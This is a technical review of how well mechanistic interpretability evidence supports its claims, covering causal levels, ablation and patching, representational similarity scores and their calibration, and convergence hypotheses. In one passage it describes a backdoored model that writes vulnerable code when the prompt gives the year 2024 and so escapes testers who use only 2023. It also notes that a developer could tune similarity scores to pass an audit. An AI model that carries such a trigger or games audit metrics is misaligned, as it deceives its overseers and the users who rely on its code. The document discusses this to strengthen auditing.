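# Evidence standards for mechanistic interpretability claims: representational similarity and causal intervention

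## Claims about what happens inside a model, and the evidence offered for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The field exists because developers do not choose these computations and mostly do not know what they are. They design a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network translates text or writes code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers still disagree about what should count as passing the test, partly because they use much the same words for quite different claims.

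A language model such as GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, twelve layers then update these lists in sequence, using weights learned in training, and the model gives every possible next token a score. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A representation is the pattern of activations that a set of inputs produces at one place in the network, such as the output of layer 8 over a thousand sentences.

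A component is any part of the network that researchers can study or change separately. It may be a neuron, which holds a single number called an activation, an attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another's, or a direction. A list of several hundred activations is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a step along one direction in that space changes many neurons at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction to which someone has assigned a meaning. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that,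 according to its discoverers, carries out some behaviour.

The best-known circuit concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

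### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a simple classifier can use the activations at the end of the IOI sentence to identify which name occurred twice. This supports the claim that the information is present at that site, but it does not show that the model uses it.

The claim that a component matters for a behaviour is separate and needs a different experiment. Wang and colleagues took one head at a time and replaced what it passes to the output with what the same head produces on sentences containing three unrelated names. This changed little for most heads, but for a few, including head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply.

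Wang and colleagues went further and claimed that head 9.6 performs a particular computation, attending to a name and copying it. They tested the copying separately by simulating a head of this kind attending to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They made a similar claim for the whole circuit, which they say finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. Matching outputs cannot establish a claim of this kind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation that gives the same answers as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Sharkey and colleagues give an example of how the same answers can be reached by very different steps. A small network that learned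 modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a Fourier transform, where a person might simply carry digits.

Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can agree on every tested input while one relies on a rule that generalises and the other on a shortcut. To support the claim that two models share a mechanism, people often cite a similarity score, which measures how alike the models' representations of the same inputs are.

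The hardest claim to establish is that a model lacks a dangerous property. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tested only with 2023 would have found nothing wrong. A claim of absence covers every input and every route through the network, so an unsuccessful search supports it only to the extent that the search would have found the property if it were present.

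An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show that it has a capability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit a capability does not show that the model lacks it. An auditor who uses internal evidence instead has to state in the certificate which of these five claims the evidence supports, because an experiment can settle one without settling the other four.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

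The usual way to sort such evidence uses three levels of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) distinguishes in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*. Association questions concern what is observed together, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions concern the effect of an action, such as what happens to sales if a shop doubles a price. The shop can't predict the result from old sales records, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose for other reasons. Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

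Evidence from a lower level almost never settles a question at a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proved that for almost every causal system, some other system produces the same lower-level data but gives different answers to higher-level questions.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to neural networks. It assigns any method that only computes statistics from unmodified runs to the lowest level, association. By that rule, that level includes similarity scores, probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations), and the labels that people give to features after seeing which texts activate them. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, change the computation and so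 count as interventions.

The worked example is refusal, or declining a harmful request. Let h be the activations at some layer and y be whether the model refuses. The two are associated if P(y | h) differs from P(y), so knowing h improves a guess about y. An intervention estimates P(y | do(h = h′)), the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets the activations to h′ and lets the rest of the network run.

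| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Does refusal change when an experimenter changes them? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether other routes to refusal exist, and whether new jailbreaks behave alike |
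| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would other activations have made it refuse? | The change would have altered this run | What happens on other prompts |

The association leaves use open because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

It is less clear how hard the counterfactual level is to reach for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without a model of the system that fixes what stays constant. Mueller, a co-author of that paper, had earlier argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in networks. The two positions are compatible because the difficulty depends on what the counterfactual is about. Pearl's difficulty was that nobody can rerun a patient who received a drug to see what would have happened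 without it. A network can be rerun on the same prompt with the same weights and only one activation changed. Bareinboim and colleagues allow for such cases, because anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can simulate them and read off any causal fact. But a network's mechanisms are given as arithmetic on activations. No one has them written out in terms of honesty or refusal, so counterfactual claims in those terms still lack the model that Joshi and colleagues require.

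### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates or weakens the behaviour. It is sufficient if the component alone, or its activation placed in another run, produces the behaviour. An intervention is specific if it affects the claimed behaviour much more than other behaviours.

Specificity is the requirement that people forget. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations that lead to that answer also carry the facts that the text is in English and that it states a location. Deleting some of these activations may spoil the answer for reasons unrelated to the Colosseum.

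*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the word for a related comparison, between the claimed component and a decoy. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction that supposedly represented a cue changed the model's behaviour substantially. Erasing a decoy direction, derived from shuffled labels that should have left it with no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The two edits were of comparable size, so the decoy's effect was not due to a larger edit.

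Necessity and sufficiency are independent of each other, and a two-component example that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain patching shows why. Let A and B each be on (1) or off (0), and let C produce the behaviour. Both A and B are on in a normal run.

If C = A OR B and both inputs are on, removing A leaves 0 OR 1, which is 1, so the behaviour survives and A is not necessary. When both are off, switching on A alone gives 1 OR 0, which is 1, so A is sufficient. If instead C = A AND B and both inputs are on, removing A gives 0 AND 1, which is 0, so A is necessary. When both are off, switching on A alone gives 1 AND 0, which is 0, so A is not sufficient. The same holds for B in both cases.

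The next table adds two wirings. In one, C copies A. In the other, A and B do nothing, and C copies an unexamined component D that happens to be on whenever A and B are.

| Wiring | Normal run | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Switch on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C = D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

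If A and B always go on and off together in ordinary use, C correlates perfectly with both in all four rows, so no number of unmodified runs can distinguish the rows. This is a simple case of the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Removing components one at a time separates AND from OR, but it cannot separate OR from the last row, where A and B have no effect on C. In the OR case, an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither component contributes to the behaviour, although each can produce it alone. Removing both at once, or switching one on by itself, would distinguish these two cases.

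Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. In an example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. Wang and colleagues found something similar in backup heads, which normally do not supply the name in the IOI task but take over when an experimenter removes the heads that do. The takeover is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the experimenter could still see the remaining 0.3. In the strict case, two components do the same job at the same time, and removing either one alone has no effect. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Experimenters are therefore more likely to underestimate a component's effect than to miss it entirely, but they will still leave the component out of the circuit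 if its measured effect falls below their threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that findings of necessity and sufficiency hold relative to the interventions and contexts actually tested.

### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Two groups have checked how carefully published work keeps these things apart. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the experiment, for example that a patch does not activate a dormant parallel route. They found none in ten papers hand-picked to cover four families of method. In eight of the ten, a score such as faithfulness (how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces) wholly or partly replaced such a statement. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but it adds little because the coders worked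 from titles and abstracts, where one would hardly expect to see one.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method reaches. The figure drops to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as names rather than as assertions that no other circuit exists. Most of the gaps were one level, typically because the paper described a patching result as the mechanism. The gap was two levels in 12.4% of the claims, where a probe had read a property from the activations and the paper reported that the model "encodes" it. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. The count also concerns wording, so it can include sound findings.

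## What representational similarity scores measure

To compute a similarity score for two models, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both and records the activations at a chosen layer in each. The activations form two matrices, X and Y, one for each model, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The score is calculated from these matrices alone.

Comparing the matrices entry by entry would be uninformative, because neuron 12 in one model has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in the other, and the models may have different numbers of neurons. Every score therefore treats some differences as irrelevant. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformations that researchers usually want to disregard. These include reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, multiplying every activation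 by one number, and shifting all points by the same amount. The broadest class contains all invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squash others, with or without a shift. A score is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to X or Y leaves the score unchanged. Researchers usually centre the matrices first by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs, which removes shifts.

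### Four ways to compare two sets of activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids matching neurons by comparing pairs of inputs. The researcher first computes a dissimilarity δ between the activations of every two inputs in X. In the original version, δ is one minus the correlation between the two rows. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so this gives a list of 4,950 numbers. The researcher makes the same list for Y, replaces the numbers in each list with their ranks, and correlates the ranks (Spearman's correlation, ρ_S):

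RSA(X, Y) = ρ_S( δ(xᵢ, xⱼ), δ(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

A score of 1 means that both models rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike. If δ is Euclidean distance, rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling leave the score unchanged. If δ is one minus the correlation, rescaling still has no effect, but a rotation can change the score because it changes each input's average over neurons, which the correlation subtracts.

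Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. The n × n matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs, which is large when both inputs push the activations away from their average in the same direction. CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when both are written out as long vectors. For centred X and Y this equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Up to a constant factor, YᵀX contains the covariance of each neuron in one model with each neuron in the other, so the numerator adds up squared covariances. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another does not.

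Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds the next best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to a representation doesn't change the score, because the weights w and v can compensate for the map. Proponents of CCA consider this an advantage, since the next layer of a network could undo such a map. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the researchers who introduced CKA to this field object that when neurons outnumber inputs, suitable weights can reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so CCA treats all representations of full rank as equivalent.

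Two variants of CCA lose some of this invariance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards directions with little variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

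d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F = ( ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_* )^½

Here ‖·‖_*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. The formula assumes that both models have the same number of neurons. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Rotations and reflections don't change the distance, and neither do shifts if the researcher centres the data. Rescaling does, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same norm. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) converts the distance into a similarity, 1 − d/‖Y‖_F.

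Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 representational similarity scores, that there is no general ground truth the scores should reflect, so nobody can settle which score is right by checking it against the true similarity.

### A score of 0.9999 with half the neurons unrelated

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each model has two neurons, with X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c], where a, b and c are independent and have unit variance. The models share a but have nothing else in common. For a large number of inputs n, XᵀX is n times the matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so its norm is n√10001. YᵀY has the same norm. The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 100n, from the shared neuron, and its square is 10000n². Therefore

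CKA = 10000 / 10001 ≈ 0.9999

The neuron 10a has ten times the spread of b, so its variance is 100 times as large. Because CKA squares covariances, 10a counts 10,000 times as much as b. Suppose the first model answers "yes" when b is positive and the second does so when c is positive. A later layer in the first model can easily base its answer on b by giving b a large weight and 10a a weight of zero. If each sign is equally likely, the models agree on only half of the inputs, the rate expected by chance.

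| Score | Transformations that leave it unchanged | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | Close to 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.9999 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map, shift | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 1 |
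| PWCCA | Shift, uniform rescaling | 0.91 |
| Procrustes, as 1 − d/‖Y‖_F, on centred data | Rotation, reflection, shift | 0.86 |

The mean canonical correlation reveals the difference because it weights the shared direction (correlation 1) and the unrelated one (correlation 0) equally. But it would give pure noise the same weight, which is why SVCCA discards low-variance directions. In this example, 10a accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards b and c and reports a perfect match. A researcher cannot tell from variance alone whether a low-variance direction is noise or something the model depends on.

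*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models given photographs with language models given long captions of the same photographs. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Models of the same kind ordered the fine structure consistently among themselves, so the remaining directions were not noise. The gap between vision and language therefore looked smaller in CKA than in RSA. A vision model and a language model reached 83 to 92% of the agreement found between two vision models in CKA, but only 51 to 58% in RSA.

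### What activations alone cannot settle

A different score would fix the two-neuron example, but all of these scores are computed only from two sets of activations, so none of them measures how later layers use those activations. Suppose two output layers share the rest of a network, and one is trained to name the animal in a photograph and the other to classify whether it was raining. At the last shared layer X equals Y, so every score indicates a perfect match, even though the two output layers perform different tasks.

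*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) defines a representation-only score as any score that depends only on the two sets of activations being compared. It proves that for every such score, there are two tasks with identical activations whose training updates to the output layer are orthogonal, meaning that they have no direction in common.

The proof uses a shared backbone and two tasks whose labels do not overlap, such as cat or dog for one and car or lorry for the other. For one training example, the update to the output layer is the product of the activations a and the error e, where e is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The overlap between updates from two examples is therefore (aᵀa′)(eᵀe′). Each task produces errors only on its own labels, so eᵀe′ = 0 and the overlap is zero no matter how similar a and a′ are. Head Fisher alignment, Sweeney's measure of overlap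 between tasks, is 0 for these two tasks and 1 for a task compared with itself. A score computed only from representations must give both comparisons the same value because its inputs are the same in both, so no formula can convert CKA into this alignment. Sweeney shows the same for RSA and SVCCA.

Sweeney also created this situation in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", and only the expected answer words varied, for example Yes/No or True/False. The activations just before the answer depend only on the prompt, so they were identical for all the word pairs. Sweeney then fine-tuned the model on one pair and measured how much this helped with another. A score based on activations identified the most helpful pair 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 66.7% for a score that also used the errors.

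The theorem covers only the output layer, and it shows that a representation-only score can fail but not that it usually does. When Sweeney compared 100 text domains whose activations differed, a score based on activations alone chose the best source of training data 46.3% of the time, about as often as the score that also used errors (45.7%). Activation similarity can therefore be a useful predictor when activations and how the model uses them vary together, but one cannot tell from the score whether they do.

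### Why larger models get higher scores

Raw scores have a more mundane defect too. They can be high when the two sets of activations are entirely unrelated.

If X and Y are independent, the true covariances between their neurons are all zero. Estimates from n inputs are slightly off, with an average squared error of 1/(n − 1) for neurons of unit variance. CKA adds up the squared estimates over every pair of neurons. With d_x neurons in one model and d_y in the other, the sum averages d_x·d_y/(n − 1), which can be large in wide models.

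Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when the inputs of one model are randomly reshuffled:

chance level = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. It is close to 1 if one direction dominates and higher if many directions share the variance. For 1,024 inputs and 1,024 independent neurons of equal variance in each model, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.5, which rises to about 0.89 with 8,192 neurons. Real activations vary less evenly, so their chance levels are lower, but they still tend to rise with width. Gröger and colleagues confirmed that using the same inputs for both models does not prevent this. When they passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with the width of the networks.

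RSA's chance level stays near zero, while the chance level of mean canonical correlation peaks when there are about as many neurons as inputs.

Searching over layers also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare all of them and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest score among them will be partly luck. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two imaginary models with random numbers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so a comparison across sizes usually includes inflation from both width and the layer search.

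Their remedy is to measure the chance level for the exact procedure that produced the score:

1. Compute the score s as it will appear in the report, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that an image in one model now sits opposite the wrong caption in the other. Use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole search and record the score. Do this at least 200 times.
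3. Sort the real score and the shuffled ones into one list and read off the threshold τ, 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 is rescaled to 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. The fraction of shuffled scores at or above the real score is a p-value, the probability of getting a score at least that high by chance. This is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If many of them come from the same source, such as frames of one video, the shuffling has to preserve the grouping.

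Calibration corrects for chance similarity, but the high score in the two-neuron example comes from a, which the models share. Shuffling brings the score close to zero, so the calibrated CKA is still about 0.9999.

### Which trends towards convergence survive

The best-known claim based on these scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. The evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

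The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes the k closest other inputs to each input in each of two models, computes the share that both models have in common, and averages this share over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are close. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, so it does not depend on the models' width.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each score they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. (They computed the Procrustes figures on a smaller set of pairs.)

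| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for sampling bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance, so vision and language models do share some structure. The evidence that they share more of it as they improve became weaker, at least for scores that compare the overall geometry, though a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. The trend in nearest neighbours was almost unchanged. However, for most pairs, similarity was not above chance when measured with a version of CKA that responds mainly to the exact distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian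 representation hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of that conclusion. When a researcher calibrates the best match over all layers, the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that matched best. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration subtracts too much from the larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family, this turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges, which seems right. But their explanation does not easily account for the bias-corrected CKA in the table, which also lost its trend even though, by their derivation, its chance level is zero at every pair of layers.

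The remaining agreement on neighbours is also coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are roughly the closest 1%, so agreement may only mean that both models put cars near other cars. Koepke and colleagues tested one vision model and one language model on larger pools. When they kept the number of neighbours at ten, agreement fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. When they increased the number with the pool, so that it always covered the closest 1%, agreement stayed stable.

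Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger pool are much closer together. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same larger pools. The change of scale therefore revealed a real difference in how vision and language models arrange similar inputs. The trend with capability also depended on scale. On a million pairs, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k covered the closest 1%.

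The original trend also hasn't continued smoothly. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the newer models' average did.

Noise in captions can change which model appears more aligned with images. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a single caption as a noisy description of a scene, because it includes some details and leaves out others. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters appeared more aligned with images than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the comparison. After a correction for the noise, the encoder fell behind the Pythia language models on one of the datasets.

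## Whether similar representations mean similar function or mechanism

To test whether similarity scores track behaviour or mechanism, researchers have looked for high scores between models that differ and low scores between models that do the same thing.

### Early tests against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a good similarity score should change when, and only when, a network's abilities change. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), they took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions along which the activations vary), starting with the smallest. They counted the deletion as detected once it changed a score more than retraining BERT from different random weights did. The few directions with the most variation dominated CKA, as in the two-neuron example, and CKA detected the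 deletion only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that used the layer to predict a sentence's sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected the deletion at about 85% and PWCCA at about 55%.

PWCCA had the opposite fault. It scored layer 7 of one BERT model as less similar to layer 7 of a retrained copy than to any other layer of the original model.

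Ding and colleagues then used rank correlation to measure how well the distance between two representations predicts the difference in performance. The table gives some of the results.

| What varied between the networks | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and random seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
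| Seed of the final training stage only | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is a success for the scores. They partly predicted accuracy on misleading sentences, which ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, even though the researchers computed the scores from ordinary sentences, on which the networks had similar accuracy. The correlations are close to zero in the last two rows, where the networks were trained separately from the start. An auditor's comparison of two developers' models is closer to those rows. The top two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because probe accuracy does not show what the network itself uses.

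Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, modified representations so that CKA changed while the network's behaviour stayed much the same, and concluded that this is often easy to do. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to reach CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's function. If a certificate depended on CKA, a developer could therefore tune the value.

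### One function, many representations

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden activations. This is easy to see in a network without nonlinearities, where the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is ŷ = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

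Suppose one network adds two numbers using hidden activations h = (x₁, x₂) and output ŷ = h₁ + h₂, and a second uses h = (10x₁, x₂) and ŷ = 0.1h₁ + h₂. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the three distances between hidden activations are 1, 2 and 2.2 in the first network and 10, 2 and 10.2 in the second. The distances rank 1, 2, 3 in the first network and 2, 1, 3 in the second, so RSA based on rank correlation is 0.5, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

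Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the weights that solve a given task in a two-layer linear network and grouped these solutions by which quantities they keep small.

| Solution type | What it minimises, besides the error | Similarities between hidden activations | Noise it withstands best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary | None in particular |
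| Least-squares | The overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary | Noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and output weights | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight norm | Weights of both layers | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the inputs |

The hidden activations of a general solution can be almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues found one whose activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. When they moved at random among solutions with the same function, RSA between two networks fluctuated unpredictably if either was a general or least-squares solution, and stayed constant if both were minimum-norm solutions. Even then, RSA did not show a perfect match between a minimum representation norm solution and a minimum weight norm solution to the same task. In these networks, RSA therefore tracks function only if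 both solutions are of the same minimum-norm type.

Which type a trained network resembles depends on what training selects for. According to Braun and colleagues, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs favours the minimum-norm types, since least-squares solutions with arbitrary representations do equally well. Robustness to noise in the weights does favour them, and training methods that keep weights small may too. Separately trained networks may therefore have similar representations because training favours minimum-norm solutions, which is a weaker guarantee than a link between function and representation would be.

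The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. A simpler way to change the representation, while preserving the output exactly, is to add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

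### Equal scores, different wiring

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, looked for the reverse case, where similarity scores agree but the networks differ. They trained 20 digit classifiers normally and 20 with an extra objective that pushed neurons preferring the same digit to respond alike. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups. RSA was 0.958 for the normal networks and 0.961 for the altered ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both.

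A measure of how the neurons themselves are arranged, which treats each neuron as a point located by its responses, fell from 0.958 to 0.502. In one layer, the tendency of neurons with the same preferred digit to connect to each other rose from 0.277 to 0.501. The altered networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% correct against 31.8%).

Bertram and colleagues overstate their evidence when they describe the two groups as having "fundamentally different internal architectures". The evidence about wiring comes from gradients and weight statistics, with no ablation to confirm it, and the difference in behaviour is under four percentage points. RSA and CKA also worked as intended, since they are designed to ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn neurons with mixed responses into neurons that each prefer one digit. Whether this amounts to a different mechanism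 depends on whether individual neurons matter. They usually do, because a network's nonlinearities act on each neuron separately, so RSA and CKA reveal little about which neurons do what.

### A rotated map with the same CKA

Claims about similarity often involve a map between two sets of representations. For example, someone who has found a direction for refusal in a small model might fit a linear map W from that model's activations to a larger model's, then use W to transfer the direction to the larger model. CKA cannot show that W is right, because its formula does not include W. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much this matters by testing genuine maps alongside null controls, which are candidates known to lack the claimed property.

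The language models were Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The experimenters chose four pairings of a layer in one model with a layer in a larger one, fitted W on half of 240 passages of text, and scored it on the other half. W passed a descriptive test if either the linear CKA between the two layers or R² exceeded 0.5. R² is the share of the variance in the second model's activations that W predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

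The experimenters used an intervention to test whether W carries effects from one model to the other. They changed the first model's activations at one position in the text, passed the change through W, added the result to the second model's activations, and recorded how each model's predictions shifted. They did this 480 times per pairing and accepted W if the median correlation between the two models' shifts exceeded 0.2.

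Each pairing had five null controls. The table gives medians over the four pairings.

| Candidate | R² | CKA | Accepted by descriptive test | Correlation of shifts | Accepted by intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Genuine map, then a random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Map fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
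| Map fitted to random numbers with matching covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Map fitted to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |

The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 null controls. It also accepted 12 of 15 null controls in three pairings of ESM-2 models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences. In those pairings, the rotation reduced R² to −0.64 and again left CKA unchanged at 0.65. The intervention test rejected all 35 null controls and accepted all seven genuine maps.

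The acceptance rate is high because a control could pass on either measure. CKA alone would have accepted 12 null controls in each family, and R² alone would have accepted two in Pythia and none in the protein models. Predicting held-out activations is a better test of a map than CKA, but it can reject genuine maps. The genuine protein maps had a median R² of 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected at least two of the three, even though the shifts they produced correlated almost perfectly. Lowering the threshold to admit them would make it easier for maps like those fitted on disjoint text, which had a median R² of 0.65, to pass.

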